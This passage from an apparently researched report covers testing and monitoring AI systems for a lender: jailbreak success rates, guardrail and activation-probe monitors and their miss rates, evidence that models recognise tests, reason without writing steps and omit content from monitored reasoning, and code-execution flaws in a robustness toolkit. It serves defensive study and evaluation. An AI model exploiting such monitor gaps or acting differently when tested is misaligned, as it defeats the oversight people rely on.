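Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an attack that fails once may succeed later. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). For example, in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at Reflection AI replayed an outside firm's recorded attacks on their company's language model, Beam. An estimated 8.27% of attempts had succeeded, but 77 of the 88 prohibited behaviours had at least one success.

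The success rate also depends on the attacker's method. In another experiment by Alfano and colleagues, an attacking agent that adapted to Beam's answers achieved half of 100 harmful objectives within 30 queries each, and 84% within 256. An older automated method needed 131 queries to reach half and achieved 54% within 256. Success rates should therefore be reported with the method and number of attempts, just as robust accuracy should be reported with the attack and budget. The release check should also report how many objectives the attacker achieved at least once.

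A system can pass a test made of old prompts and still fail on new ones. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested a detector of requests for help with cyberattacks. It missed 2.41% of attacks that used existing jailbreaks but 42.46% of new attacks that a language model wrote for the test. A test suite containing only published prompts would have greatly overstated the detector's reliability. Suppliers can also train their models to refuse well-known prompts without making them much harder to attack in other ways.

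According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of request, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, but they still found weaknesses in every system they tested. The lender could keep one fixed set of test prompts to compare versions and generate a new set for each major release.

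### Who maintains the suites

Promptfoo's independence has become less certain. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would buy the company, according to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026). OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents, and to continue the open-source project, which Promptfoo also promised to maintain. CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition* quotes co-founder Michael D'Angelo as saying that Promptfoo would keep supporting models from several suppliers.

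These promises matter to a lender that uses the suite to compare OpenAI's models with a rival's. NVIDIA and Microsoft also have commercial interests in AI, so switching to garak or PyRIT would not remove the conflict of interest. Because the code is open, the lender can check how a suite scores answers and keep a copy of the version it uses. It should also store its prompts and results in a format that another suite can read.

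OpenAI says that more than 25% of Fortune 500 companies use Promptfoo's tools. That suggests wider use than anything found for ART or CleverHans, but the figure does not separate companies that use the tools to block releases from those where one team tried them once.

### When the supplier changes the model

The lender's registry can store a hash of its loan model, but not of a language model the lender can't download. For that model, the lender has to rely on the supplier's version name. If the supplier offers both a general name that always refers to the newest model and a dated name that stays with one version, the lender should use the dated name. It should store that name with the assistant's instructions, settings, guardrail versions and test results.

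Even if the model's name stays fixed, the supplier may change the filters or software around it without telling the lender. The lender can check for such changes by running, say, 100 attack prompts and 100 harmless questions each night. Because answers vary at random, one unusual answer means little. If the attack success rate or the number of refusals stays higher for several nights, the lender should rerun the full suite and ask the supplier what has changed.

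The lender may also be unable to return to an earlier version once the supplier has retired it. It could ask for advance notice in its contract and keep a tested alternative from another supplier. The simplest fallback is for the loan officers to switch off the summaries and read the documents.

### Guardrails

A guardrail screens text on its way into or out of the model. An input filter can run while the model starts its answer, but an output filter has to check text before releasing it. If a filter takes 300 milliseconds and an agent completes a task in 20 steps, checking every step adds six seconds.

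Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that its own guardrails raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from real use, or about 19 more refusals. The guardrails also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. With the same increase in refusal rate, an assistant with 10,000 conversations a day would refuse 38 more daily.

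An average can hide much higher error rates on difficult but harmless questions. Kramár and colleagues tested Google's Gemini models as filters, with a fixed prompt asking them to identify requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding requests but 14.09% of harmless security questions, and it missed 8.58% of short attacks. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged about half as many of the harmless security questions (6.71%) but missed almost twice as many attacks (16.01%).

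The lender would have a similar problem with fraud, because a customer who reports a stolen identity uses many of the same words as a thief. The lender should measure refusals on real questions about fraud as well as on ordinary conversations. If attacks are rare, most alarms will be false, as with the detectors of adversarial examples.

### Classifiers that read a model's activations

Activation probes are closer to routine production use than any other interpretability method. As a language model processes each token, its layers compute lists of thousands of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to use those numbers to detect something, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results.

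A probe needs little computation because it uses activations the language model has already produced. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model, with virtually no extra computation. The probe's score can show which passage triggered an alert, but unlike an attribution, it doesn't explain why the model gave its answer.

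Kramár and colleagues developed probes for Gemini at Google DeepMind and had the most trouble with long prompts. A probe that averages its scores over all tokens can miss a short harmful request surrounded by hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code. A probe that uses the highest score instead is more likely to raise a false alarm on a long harmless prompt, because each token adds another chance of one. One such probe flagged 82% of such prompts. The probe they selected averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

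| Classifier | Ordinary coding requests flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Newly written attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 1.05% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 47.56% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.3% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 20.65% |

The paper combines these and other results into one weighted error, which is 2.64% for the selected probe and 2.04% for Flash. False alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks, so the weighted error can stay low even though the probe missed 42% of the newly written attacks. The paper also states that one of the probes outperformed every language model tested, but in the results table both Flash and Pro have lower errors than that probe.

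The best results came from combining both kinds of classifier in a cascade, where the probe allows requests with low scores, blocks those with high scores and sends the uncertain ones to a language model. A cascade with Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap for most settings, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

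In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic also found that linear probes on Claude Sonnet 4 were nearly as robust as separate classifiers when both refused 0.1% of conversations in a public collection. The comparison used about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to obtain dangerous information about weapons. Combining probes with separate classifiers helps because the two tended to make different mistakes. If each missed 10% of attacks independently, only 1% would get past both, but if they always missed the same attacks, using both would catch no more than using one.

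Companies already run such systems. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes now in the public versions of Gemini, and *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both deployed cascades that start with a probe. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes as the first layer in monitoring the company's internal use of AI agents. A reviewing model, an investigating agent and human staff come later.

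The clearest case of an interpretability tool deployed outside the model developers is at Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. Rakuten uses a detector from the interpretability company Goodfire to find personal data in text before sending it to other suppliers, according to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast interview with Goodfire staff. Rakuten could not train the detector on real customers' data, so a detector trained on artificial examples had to work on real text, in both English and Japanese. The interview with the vendor is evidence that the detector is deployed, but not that it is accurate. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that Goodfire has since built to detect models cheating on their tasks.

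Alfano and colleagues published more detailed results in November 2026. Their probe for Beam has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running memory of the conversation. They compared it with Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model prompted to act as a filter. They set both to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set, and then measured them on new sessions:

| Test | Probe | Kimi K3 |
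|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.83% | 7.21% |
| Harmful sessions detected | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.44% | 5.85% |
| Harmless sessions from a separate set of coding work flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The probe was much better than Kimi K3 at finding the harmful passage. The two were almost equal at recognising that a session contained harm somewhere, and Kimi K3 raised fewer false alarms on the coding work. A company that wants to stop an agent mid-task benefits most from the probe, while one that reviews whole sessions afterwards may gain little.

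The comparison may also favour the probe, because a language-model judge labelled both the probe's training data and the test data. The probe could learn the judge's labelling patterns, whereas Kimi K3 had only a written policy. The judge also made mistakes. When the researchers inspected passages from harmful sessions that the probe had flagged but the judge had labelled harmless, many appeared harmful.

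In the replay of recorded attacks, the probe reduced the estimated share of attempts that succeeded unflagged from 8.27% to 0.56%. For 16 of the 88 behaviours, at least one attack still succeeded unflagged. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so an attacker that could adapt to the probe might do better.

With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing the model's graphics processors, the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds and total output fell by 4.8%. Running the probe on a separate processor reduced the loss to 0.6%, but the company would have to pay for that processor.

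The lender can't add such a probe to a rented model, because the supplier doesn't share the model's activations. The lender could host an open model itself, which would require engineers and hardware, or ask the supplier for error rates on questions like those its customers ask. A probe also works for only one model and one policy, so the team that runs it would have to retrain and retest it for each new model.

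### Written reasoning as a logged explanation

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because this text is in ordinary language, saving it seems like an easy way to explain a decision. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended monitoring the chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but warned that this method misses some cases and that future models' reasoning might become less informative.

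Customers of the main suppliers often can't see the full text of a model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of suppliers' documentation as of May 2026, found that OpenAI returned only summaries. Anthropic's default varied by model and, for some, omitted the reasoning altogether. A lender that stores a summary therefore can't check what it left out.

Even a model's full written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that translates activations into text. One language model describes the activations in words, and another tries to reconstruct them from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, this method revealed cases in which the activations indicated that the model had recognised a test,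 although its written text never mentioned one. Other methods supported the finding. Attack suites may therefore give misleading results, because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently with customers.

The problem has grown during 2026. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that AISI tested leading models before their release and found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site ifeng Tech (凤凰网科技) gives some of the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed problems that would take about six minutes at most. Summarising a loan file is a different kind of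 task, but the result makes it unsafe to assume that a model has to write down the steps that led to its answer.

AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. As ifeng Tech notes, these models had explicit instructions, and AISI gave no figures for how often models omit such content in ordinary use.

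Better control over the reasoning doesn't always make it less informative. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control with what a separate monitor could detect from the reasoning alone, such as whether a hint had influenced the answer. Across 12 models, the relationship depended on the task and on how the researchers measured it.

Some of the causes of less reliable reasoning lie in training, which the lender does not control. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) studies badly specified rewards and lists other possible causes, including training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning and accidentally letting the reasoning affect its grades. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on, including that the monitor catches harm. If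 suppliers published these indicators for every model version, their customers could see whether the reasoning had become less reliable.

The lender can test some of this if its supplier returns the reasoning or a summary of it. It could add a colleague's note recommending approval to a test file, then run the assistant 20 times with the note and 20 times without it. If the note makes the summaries more favourable but the logged reasoning never mentions it, the log is a poor guide to what influenced the summaries. The lender should also log which documents the assistant opened, which tools it used and what it changed. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

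The lender has a better record of the loan decision itself, because the tree model can still produce the score and TreeSHAP can still produce the reasons. The lender can reproduce those reasons later from the stored model and inputs. The language model would only put them into plain words, and a simple program could reject any letter that omitted a reason or added one.

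## Why do integrations break or get withdrawn?

Integrations usually break because the software around them changes and nobody updates the connecting code. Companies also withdraw tools that still work, or start charging for them. Both have happened to robustness and explanation tools since 2024, so a lender that built its pipeline on the affected tools would have had to replace parts of it even if its models hadn't changed.

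### How long attack libraries stay active

*Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 tools on GitHub. Eleven came from an earlier comparison, and 17 qualified out of 334 further candidates inspected by hand. On 21 January 2026, five tools were active, 22 were inactive, and one, Microsoft's PromptBench, was archived, meaning that its owner had made the code read-only.

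A tool counted as active if its main branch had received at least one commit (a recorded change to the code) in the previous 180 days. The table lists the five active tools, followed by four inactive ones from earlier examples:

| Tool | First commit | Last commit | Contributors | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 2017 | 2025 | 109 | Active |
| SecML-Malware | 2019 | 2025 | 6 | Active |
| SecML-Torch | 2023 | 2025 | 10 | Active |
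| LLMart | 2024 | 2025 | 4 | Active |
| ASTRA-RL | 2025 | 2025 | 7 | Active |
| CleverHans | 2016 | 2023 | 108 | Inactive |
| Foolbox | 2017 | 2024 | 32 | Inactive |
| AdverTorch | 2018 | 2022 | 16 | Inactive |
| AutoAttack | 2020 | 2023 | 15 | Inactive |

A tool's popularity is a poor guide to whether it is still maintained. CleverHans had 6,402 GitHub stars, which work like bookmarks, more than any other tool in the study. It gained 221 of them in 2025, although its last commit was in 2023. Among the active tools, only ART had more than ten contributors, so any of the others could become inactive if a few people stopped contributing.

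The estimated median time from a tool's first commit to inactivity was 40.63 months, or about 3.4 years, allowing for tools that were still active when the study ended. The estimated chance of remaining active was 92.44% after one year and 30.42% after five. If a company adopts a library that is one year old and still active, the chance that it will be active four years later is therefore 30.42 / 92.44, or about 33%. For two such libraries, the chance that both will be active is about 11%, assuming that whether one stays active doesn't affect the other.

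One passage in the paper gives a shorter median of 34.7 months. The paper does not explain the difference, but it is almost exactly 180 days, so the lower figure probably measures inactivity from a tool's last commit rather than 180 days later. Both medians are around three years.

The 180-day rule is strict. Six of the 22 inactive tools had received a commit earlier in 2025, so a one-year rule might have counted as many as 11 tools as active. But the search may have overstated the share of active tools, because it favoured tools with many stars and could have missed obscure ones.

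An inactive library may still work well. FGSM is a fixed formula, so a correct implementation needs no new code unless the software it depends on changes. Owotogbe and colleagues note that an inactive project may be finished, or its developers may be working on another branch or in private. They advise checking an inactive tool against current frameworks before relying on it. The lender's exhaustive test of income and job tenure needs only the model's predictions, so it would work without any attack library.

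An active project can still take a long time to close issues (reported problems or requests). ART's maintainers took 173 days on average, compared with about 80 for CleverHans. ART had closed 903 issues, though, and its users may have reported harder problems.

At least 20 of the 28 tools came from universities. Owotogbe and colleagues suggest that work on such tools may slow once a paper is published or a grant ends, but they did not interview the maintainers. Evasion accounted for 89.1% of the attack support in these tools, so companies that want to test for poisoning have fewer alternatives if a library stops working.

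### What maintenance involves

An attack library has to call the framework that runs the model, such as PyTorch. If a new PyTorch version renames a function, changes a default setting or returns a result in a different form, the library may crash or silently produce wrong results. Its maintainers then have to adapt it, often while still supporting the older version.

Owotogbe and colleagues searched the tools' issues and proposed code changes for signs of maintenance work. They found 320 records that mentioned an API, the set of functions through which one program calls another, and 104 that mentioned deprecation, a warning that a function will be removed. Maintainers closed half of the finished API records within about five days, but some stayed open far longer, which raised the average to 54 days. In a manual check of 120 matches from all the search terms, 118 concerned maintenance. These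 figures show that such problems are common, but they don't measure how many hours the fixes take.

Explanation libraries need the same kind of work. Alibi's maintainers set upper limits on the versions of other packages it accepts. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of alibi* lists a single release that raised the limits for TensorFlow, SHAP and Numba, a package that speeds up Python code. If nobody raises the limits, a company has to keep old versions of those packages wherever it runs Alibi. Two libraries also can't share a Python environment if one accepts only versions of SHAP below 0.44 and the other needs version 0.46.

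Saved explainers can also stop working. One model-serving platform's *Release notes* warn that SHAP 0.46 does not support Kernel SHAP explainers saved with older versions, so the platform lets users choose which version to run. Seldon's *Model Explanations* says that the older of the company's two explanation servers requires Alibi 0.6.4 and Python 3.7, which stopped receiving security fixes in June 2023. The newer server does not have this requirement.

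Integrations can also break when the platform underneath them changes. According to Red Hat's *Support removals*, OpenShift AI 2.25 deprecated both an early version of the interface for its TrustyAI service and KServe's serverless mode. A team that used both would have to migrate twice just to keep the same explanations.

A robustness library can also go out of date while it still runs. DEEPSEC, one of the 28 tools, received its last commit in 2019, the year before AutoAttack appeared. A model could withstand all 16 of DEEPSEC's attacks and still fail against AutoAttack, and the pipeline would report no error. Someone therefore has to follow attack research as well as PyTorch updates.

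### Alibi becomes a paid product

On 22 January 2024, Seldon changed the licence for all future releases of Alibi Explain (its explanation library), Alibi Detect (which detects drift and unusual inputs) and Seldon Core (its model-serving platform). The Apache 2.0 licence had let anyone use the Alibi libraries for free, including in a commercial service. The new Business Source License lets anyone read the code and test with it but requires payment for production use (Seldon, 2024).

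Seldon's reasons were commercial. It thought the projects were worth more than their price and wanted more control over how others made money from them. It kept MLServer, its basic serving product, under Apache 2.0.

According to Seldon's *Licensing FAQs*, the new terms begin with Alibi Explain 0.9.5 and Alibi Detect 0.11.5, and earlier versions remain free. Each new version changes to Apache 2.0 four years after its release, so the first will become free in 2028 at the earliest. By then it will be four years behind the packages it depends on, unless someone else has updated it.

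Seldon counts any model outside development, testing or staging as a production model. The lender could apparently use a new Alibi release for free to examine a candidate model, but would need a commercial licence to explain decisions about real applicants or to run a nightly job that monitors the live model's explanations. Modifying the new code does not avoid the fee, because modified versions keep the same licence. The lender could instead build on the last free version and maintain it itself.

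### What became of KServe's explainers

KServe once offered a wide choice of these tools. Its platform overview, *Highly scalable and standards based*, lists Alibi, AI Explainability 360 and Captum for explanations, and ART and Alibi Detect among its monitoring tools.

KServe removed its dependency on Alibi in May 2024, less than four months after the licence change. KServe's announcement about serving language models, *From Serverless Predictive Inference to Generative Inference* (2024), mentions the removal in one line near the end.

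The announcement gives no reason, but the most likely one is the new licence. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which supports open-source infrastructure projects, warns in *Third Party Dependencies that have been Relicensed to Source Available* that a project's licence may no longer match that of a component that has moved to the Business Source License. The guidance is for the CNCF's own projects, but KServe, like them, uses Apache 2.0, and a company that ran it with a new version of Alibi could have owed Seldon a fee. KServe's developers may also have wanted one fewer dependency to maintain.

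The robustness explainer outlasted Alibi, at least in KServe's documentation, which in January 2026 still explained how to attach ART to a classifier of handwritten digits. The component may not work with current software, since an example can stay online long after anyone last ran it. KServe's list of changes between version 0.16 and the first release candidate of version 0.18 does not mention explainers. Most of the changes concern language models, security patches and the project's own tests and build tools. But KServe also added a server for conventional predictive models in that period, so it has not abandoned them.

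KServe users can still get explanations from the TrustyAI component, described in KServe's *TrustyAI explainer*. Developers created its code repository in April 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *KServe TrustyAI explainer*, and as of early December had last updated it in late August.

Switching from Alibi to this component could change the explanations. The new component has no equivalent of Alibi's Anchor rules. It takes its SHAP background data partly from recent requests, keeping ten in memory by default, and adds artificial rows. The same loan application could therefore get different feature contributions a week later, even if the model hasn't changed.

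KServe's example also uses whichever version of the component is labelled "latest", so a restart could change what the lender's service returns even if the lender hasn't changed its own files.

Seldon has also reduced its support for older Alibi integrations. The release notes for Seldon Core 1.19.0 list old Alibi examples among those removed or disabled. In the same notes, Seldon tells users to check their own code against Python 3.12.

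### Google and Amazon scale back their services

Google deprecated Vertex Explainable AI, its managed explanation service, on 16 March 2026. Google stopped adding features that day and plans to shut the service down on 16 March 2027. After that, any pipeline that still calls it will get an error. Google suggests SHAP and LIME as alternatives.

Amazon's change is less drastic. It closed SageMaker Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026, but existing customers can keep using it. AWS promises to maintain its security and availability but plans no new features.

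Customers who leave Clarify have to rebuild the surrounding workflow as well as the calculation. AWS recommends scheduled SHAP jobs, published formulas for measuring bias, and separate services to store the results and send alerts, and it provides example code for combining them. A company with a Clarify check in its SageMaker pipeline has to replace that step, and it may need to keep the old reports for audits. It should also keep the baseline files, because without them it can't tell whether a change in live attributions began before or after the switch.

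Microsoft's comparable product is the Responsible AI dashboard in Azure Machine Learning. Google's and Amazon's decisions do not show that Microsoft will withdraw it too. The dashboard uses the open-source package InterpretML to generate its explanations, so a team could still generate them without the dashboard.

### Why the cloud companies pulled back

Neither Google nor Amazon gave a reason or usage figures in its notice. Low demand would explain both decisions. In the interviews by Bhatt and colleagues, explanations mostly went to a company's own engineers, who can run SHAP without a managed service. But those interviews took place years before the notices and did not cover the cloud products. Seldon described Alibi as widely used when it began charging for it, but the company had a commercial incentive to do so.

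There is more direct evidence of a shift towards language models. In its list of withdrawn services, Google directs users of AutoML Text, a tool for building text classifiers, to its Gemini models. AWS directs customers who want to evaluate language models to Bedrock, its service for such models, but says Bedrock does not replace Clarify's explanations of conventional models. KServe's recent changes follow the same trend. This evidence shows where these developers are putting their effort, but it does not show that their customers have stopped using conventional models.

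Good open-source libraries are at most part of the explanation, because they make a hosted version unprofitable only if too few customers will pay for the convenience. According to AWS, Clarify itself uses the SHAP library, so customers who switch lose convenience but keep the method. However, cloud companies often sell hosted versions of free software, and AWS's own replacement plan includes a managed version of MLflow, which is also free.

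Google's list fits that interpretation. It has 16 entries, so withdrawing a service seems fairly routine. But Vertex Explainable AI is the only entry for which Google directs users to open-source libraries instead of another Google product or a partner. Google apparently saw no need for its own successor. Most plausibly, hosted explanations earned too little to compete with language models for engineers' time. Usage figures from either company would test this.

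### Security holes in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

Three security flaws in ART became public on 12 May 2026. All are in the component that runs robustness tests through Kubeflow, in versions up to 1.20.1, and each can let an attacker run their own code on the machine that does the testing. Their identifiers come from CVE, a public catalogue of security flaws. The severity scores run from 0 to 10:

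| Flaw | Where the attacker's code could enter | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-31228 | The names of the loss function and optimizer | 8.8 or 9.8 |
| CVE-2026-31229 | The model file | 9.8 |
| CVE-2026-31230 | The input shape and value range | 8.8 |

CVE-2026-31228 and CVE-2026-31230 involve Python's eval function, which runs text as code. The component used eval to interpret settings, such as the range of pixel values, so anyone who could change those settings could insert their own commands. A safer program would accept only numbers or names from a fixed list.

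CVE-2026-31229 concerns how the component opens saved models. PyTorch files can use pickle, a Python format that can contain code that runs when a program loads the file. PyTorch has a setting that accepts only the model's weights and other simple data, but according to Averlon's record, the component did not turn it on. The setting has been on by default since PyTorch 2.6, so the danger should be greatest for teams on older versions.

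The two scores for CVE-2026-31228 reflect different assumptions about the attacker. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-31228* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives 9.8. Red Hat gives 8.8 because it assumes the attacker already has an account with limited rights; if no account were needed, the same flaw would score 9.8. Red Hat's assumption fits a company where only staff can start pipelines, but NIST's record had no score of its own that could help resolve the difference.

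The model-loading flaw is most serious for companies that test other people's models. Nearly half the respondents in Grosse and colleagues' 2023 survey took models from third parties and trained them further. A team might run a robustness test because it does not trust such a model, but if the model file is malicious, the test would open it. The test job may also have access to customer data. If the job can write to the model registry, an attacker could record a passing result for a model that failed.

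None of the flaws are in ART's attack algorithms. A lender that calls ART from its own script does not run the Kubeflow component, but its script could contain the same mistakes.

The effect on Red Hat's OpenShift AI, which includes ART, is less clear than the scores suggest. Red Hat says the product is susceptible to CVE-2026-31230 and advises customers to restrict who can create or change Kubeflow pipelines. It also says the flaw in CVE-2026-31228 is present in OpenShift AI. But Red Hat's August 2026 status file lists only four parts of the product, all KServe components, and marks all four as unaffected. Three do not contain the vulnerable code, and the fourth never runs it.

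Red Hat's public trackers listed no fixed version of ART in the summer of 2026. *Bug 2476522 (CVE-2026-31228)* (2026), *Bug 2476638 (CVE-2026-31229)* (2026) and *Bug 2476634 (CVE-2026-31230)* (2026) all had the status "new" and were last changed between 22 June and 8 July. ART's maintainers may have released a fix since then, or one that Red Hat didn't record, so a team should check ART's release notes and the component's code before using it.

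ART had these flaws even though it was one of the five active tools and received regular commits. Most users also don't benefit from commits until they appear in a release. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)* (Cankurt, March 2026) still listed 1.20.1, from July 2025, as the latest version.

### Precautions

Pinning, which means fixing the exact version of every package a job uses, protects the lender from unexpected updates. The lender could also store the whole test environment as a container image, a file that holds a program and everything it needs to run. It should identify the image by its hash instead of a label such as "latest", and keep its own copy in case the original disappears.

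Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording each robustness tool's version or commit, settings and maintenance status on the day of the test, along with the framework version. The lender can also use the explainer settings and background data in its registry to rebuild a saved explainer that a new version of SHAP won't load.

But a pinned version keeps its security holes. A team that froze ART at 1.20.1 together with an old version of PyTorch would keep all three flaws published in May. The lender should therefore test upgrades regularly, for example every quarter. It could run the old and new environments on the same payslip network, with the same photographs and random seeds. If robust accuracy rises from 55% to 61%, the model hasn't improved, and somebody should find out which package caused the change before the lender switches to the new environment.

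The lender should also isolate its test jobs. Each job could run in its own container with no internet access, read-only copies of the model and test data, and permission to write a single results file. A separate program would check that the file contains only the expected numbers and then copy them into the registry. Malicious code could still fake the result for the model under test, but it could not reach the loan database or alter another model's results. To reduce the risk of a faked result, the job should reject any model file that contains more than weights. Separate containers also let the lender use two libraries that require incompatible versions of SHAP.

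A thin internal interface reduces the work of replacing a library. The lender could write one function that takes a loan application and returns the feature contributions, and another that takes a model, a sample and a threat model and returns the altered inputs. Only these two functions would call SHAP or ART directly. A company that had wrapped Vertex Explainable AI this way could switch to SHAP by rewriting one function.

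An interface like this can also hide differences between tools. Two explainers might both give missed payments a contribution of 0.09, one in probability and the other in log-odds, or they might use different baselines. The function should return the method, scale and baseline with each contribution. Before switching, the lender should compare the main reasons the two explainers give for stored applications.

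Each tool also needs a named maintainer inside the company, because warnings of changes are easy to miss. Google gave a year's notice, but Seldon changed its terms for new releases on the day it announced the new terms, and KServe reported the removal of Alibi in a single line. The maintainer, or a deputy when the maintainer is away, would read the release notes, licence terms and security records and test each upgrade.

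The maintainer also needs the authority to repair a broken test quickly. If the pipeline blocks any model without a test result, a broken library stops every release, and a team with a deadline may be tempted to switch the test off. A maintainer who has kept the last working environment can restore the test within minutes and look for the fault afterwards.

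## What stops organisations once the software works?

A company can have working, well-maintained tools and still not use them. Someone has to be responsible for the tests, understand the results and have the authority to delay a release, and interview studies suggest that many companies have no such person. The studies largely agree on the obstacles but give much less evidence on how to remove them.

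*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who build AI systems in companies. The studies cover "responsible AI", which includes fairness, explainability, privacy, security and safety. Most concern predictive models. About two-thirds used interviews, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. Around 80% included participants from the United States, and only nine studies included anyone from Asia.

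### What has improved

In the studies published before 2022, practitioners often improvised explanations without guidance, and many had never heard of the toolkits that researchers showed them. Studies since 2023 describe more settled practices at some companies, including formal requirements for explanations, internal audits and staff dedicated to responsible AI. Engineers adapt the output of SHAP and LIME for the people who will read it, and more organisations use AI Explainability 360. Some companies also count good documentation of model tests towards employees' performance targets.

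These findings come mostly from different people in different years, so part of the change may reflect who agreed to take part. One study avoids this problem because its author interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners saw a general shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

The progress may not extend to testing models' robustness to attacks. Deng and colleagues trace only the three tasks that researchers have studied most: fairness testing, explainability and documentation.

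### Nobody owns the task

For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers about attacks on their models. Nearly half did not know of adversarial machine learning, and only one had put a defence in place. The researchers recruited through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, so the sample may not represent permanent staff. However, the job advertisement did not mention security, so it was less likely than Grosse and colleagues' surveys to attract people already interested in attacks.

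Only one participant knew of a team dedicated to dealing with attacks on models. Others thought the job belonged to a security programmer, the IT department, the web developers or the company's owner. Some took precautions on their own initiative, such as removing private information from a dataset, but others did only what their role required.

In a poisoning attack, harmful records enter when one team collects the data, a second team trains on them, and the damage appears only after a third team has released the model. Mink and colleagues found that such teams often knew little about each other's work. Several data scientists treated the data they received as safe without knowing whether anyone had checked it.

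The dishonest broker's sham loans could get past the lender in this way. The data engineers see complete records, the data scientists see a model that predicts well, and the security staff see no intrusion. Each group has done its job, but nobody has asked why one small firm's employees are suddenly borrowing so much.

### What each side does not know

A data scientist in banking told Mink and colleagues that the data science and security teams had never worked on a project together, and still expected the security team's protections to cover the models. Those protections may keep intruders out, but they do not stop a paying client from extracting information through ordinary queries. Another participant, whose company offered its models through an interface open to outsiders, believed that an attacker would have to break into the company's internal systems to use adversarial examples. In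 fact, anyone with access to the interface could try them.

Training did little to correct such mistakes. Company courses covered passwords and phishing, and no participant had come across attacks on models in an online course. Three had studied them at university. Each could name at least one threat, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms. None of the 21 knew of any attack library. One participant tested models by inviting colleagues to enter anything they liked and promising a treat to whoever broke the model. This may expose poor handling of odd inputs, but it is unlikely to find the weaknesses a gradient attack would.

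Knowledge of machine learning may not be enough to make people worry about attacks. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals. Concern about attacks was associated with education or work experience in security, but had no statistically significant link with a background in machine learning. This result is very tentative because only two of the 12 had not worked in machine learning, and the researchers recruited partly at a cybersecurity conference.

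The more common problem with explanation tools is that people use them but misread the results. Deng and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and used them to explain away suspicious model behaviour. Studies from 2023 to 2025 found the same habit. For example, the lender's SHAP chart might show that the most important feature is the date a clerk last updated the file. If clerks update files after a default, the model has learned from information it won't have when someone applies. A data scientist who invents a plausible reason for the feature's importance will release a broken model with more confidence than without the chart.

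Data scientists and engineers struggle to explain SHAP and LIME results to managers and compliance staff, who in turn find it hard to translate a policy into a technical task. More than 120 of the 161 studies report that even the people responsible for this work often lack the expertise to do it well.

### A failed check delays a launch

More than 120 studies also report that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other development work. The people who do it often have to work within a timetable and budget set by the product team, which leaves time for only a superficial evaluation. According to Deng and colleagues, managers tend to push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups find it hardest to spare the time.

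Mink and colleagues heard similar objections to defences against attacks. One participant said that short project schedules left no time to add defences. Another estimated that a company would need three or four specialists, costing millions of dollars a year. A third, who worked on financial models, thought a bank would reject any defence that reduced accuracy, because the lower accuracy would lose the bank money.

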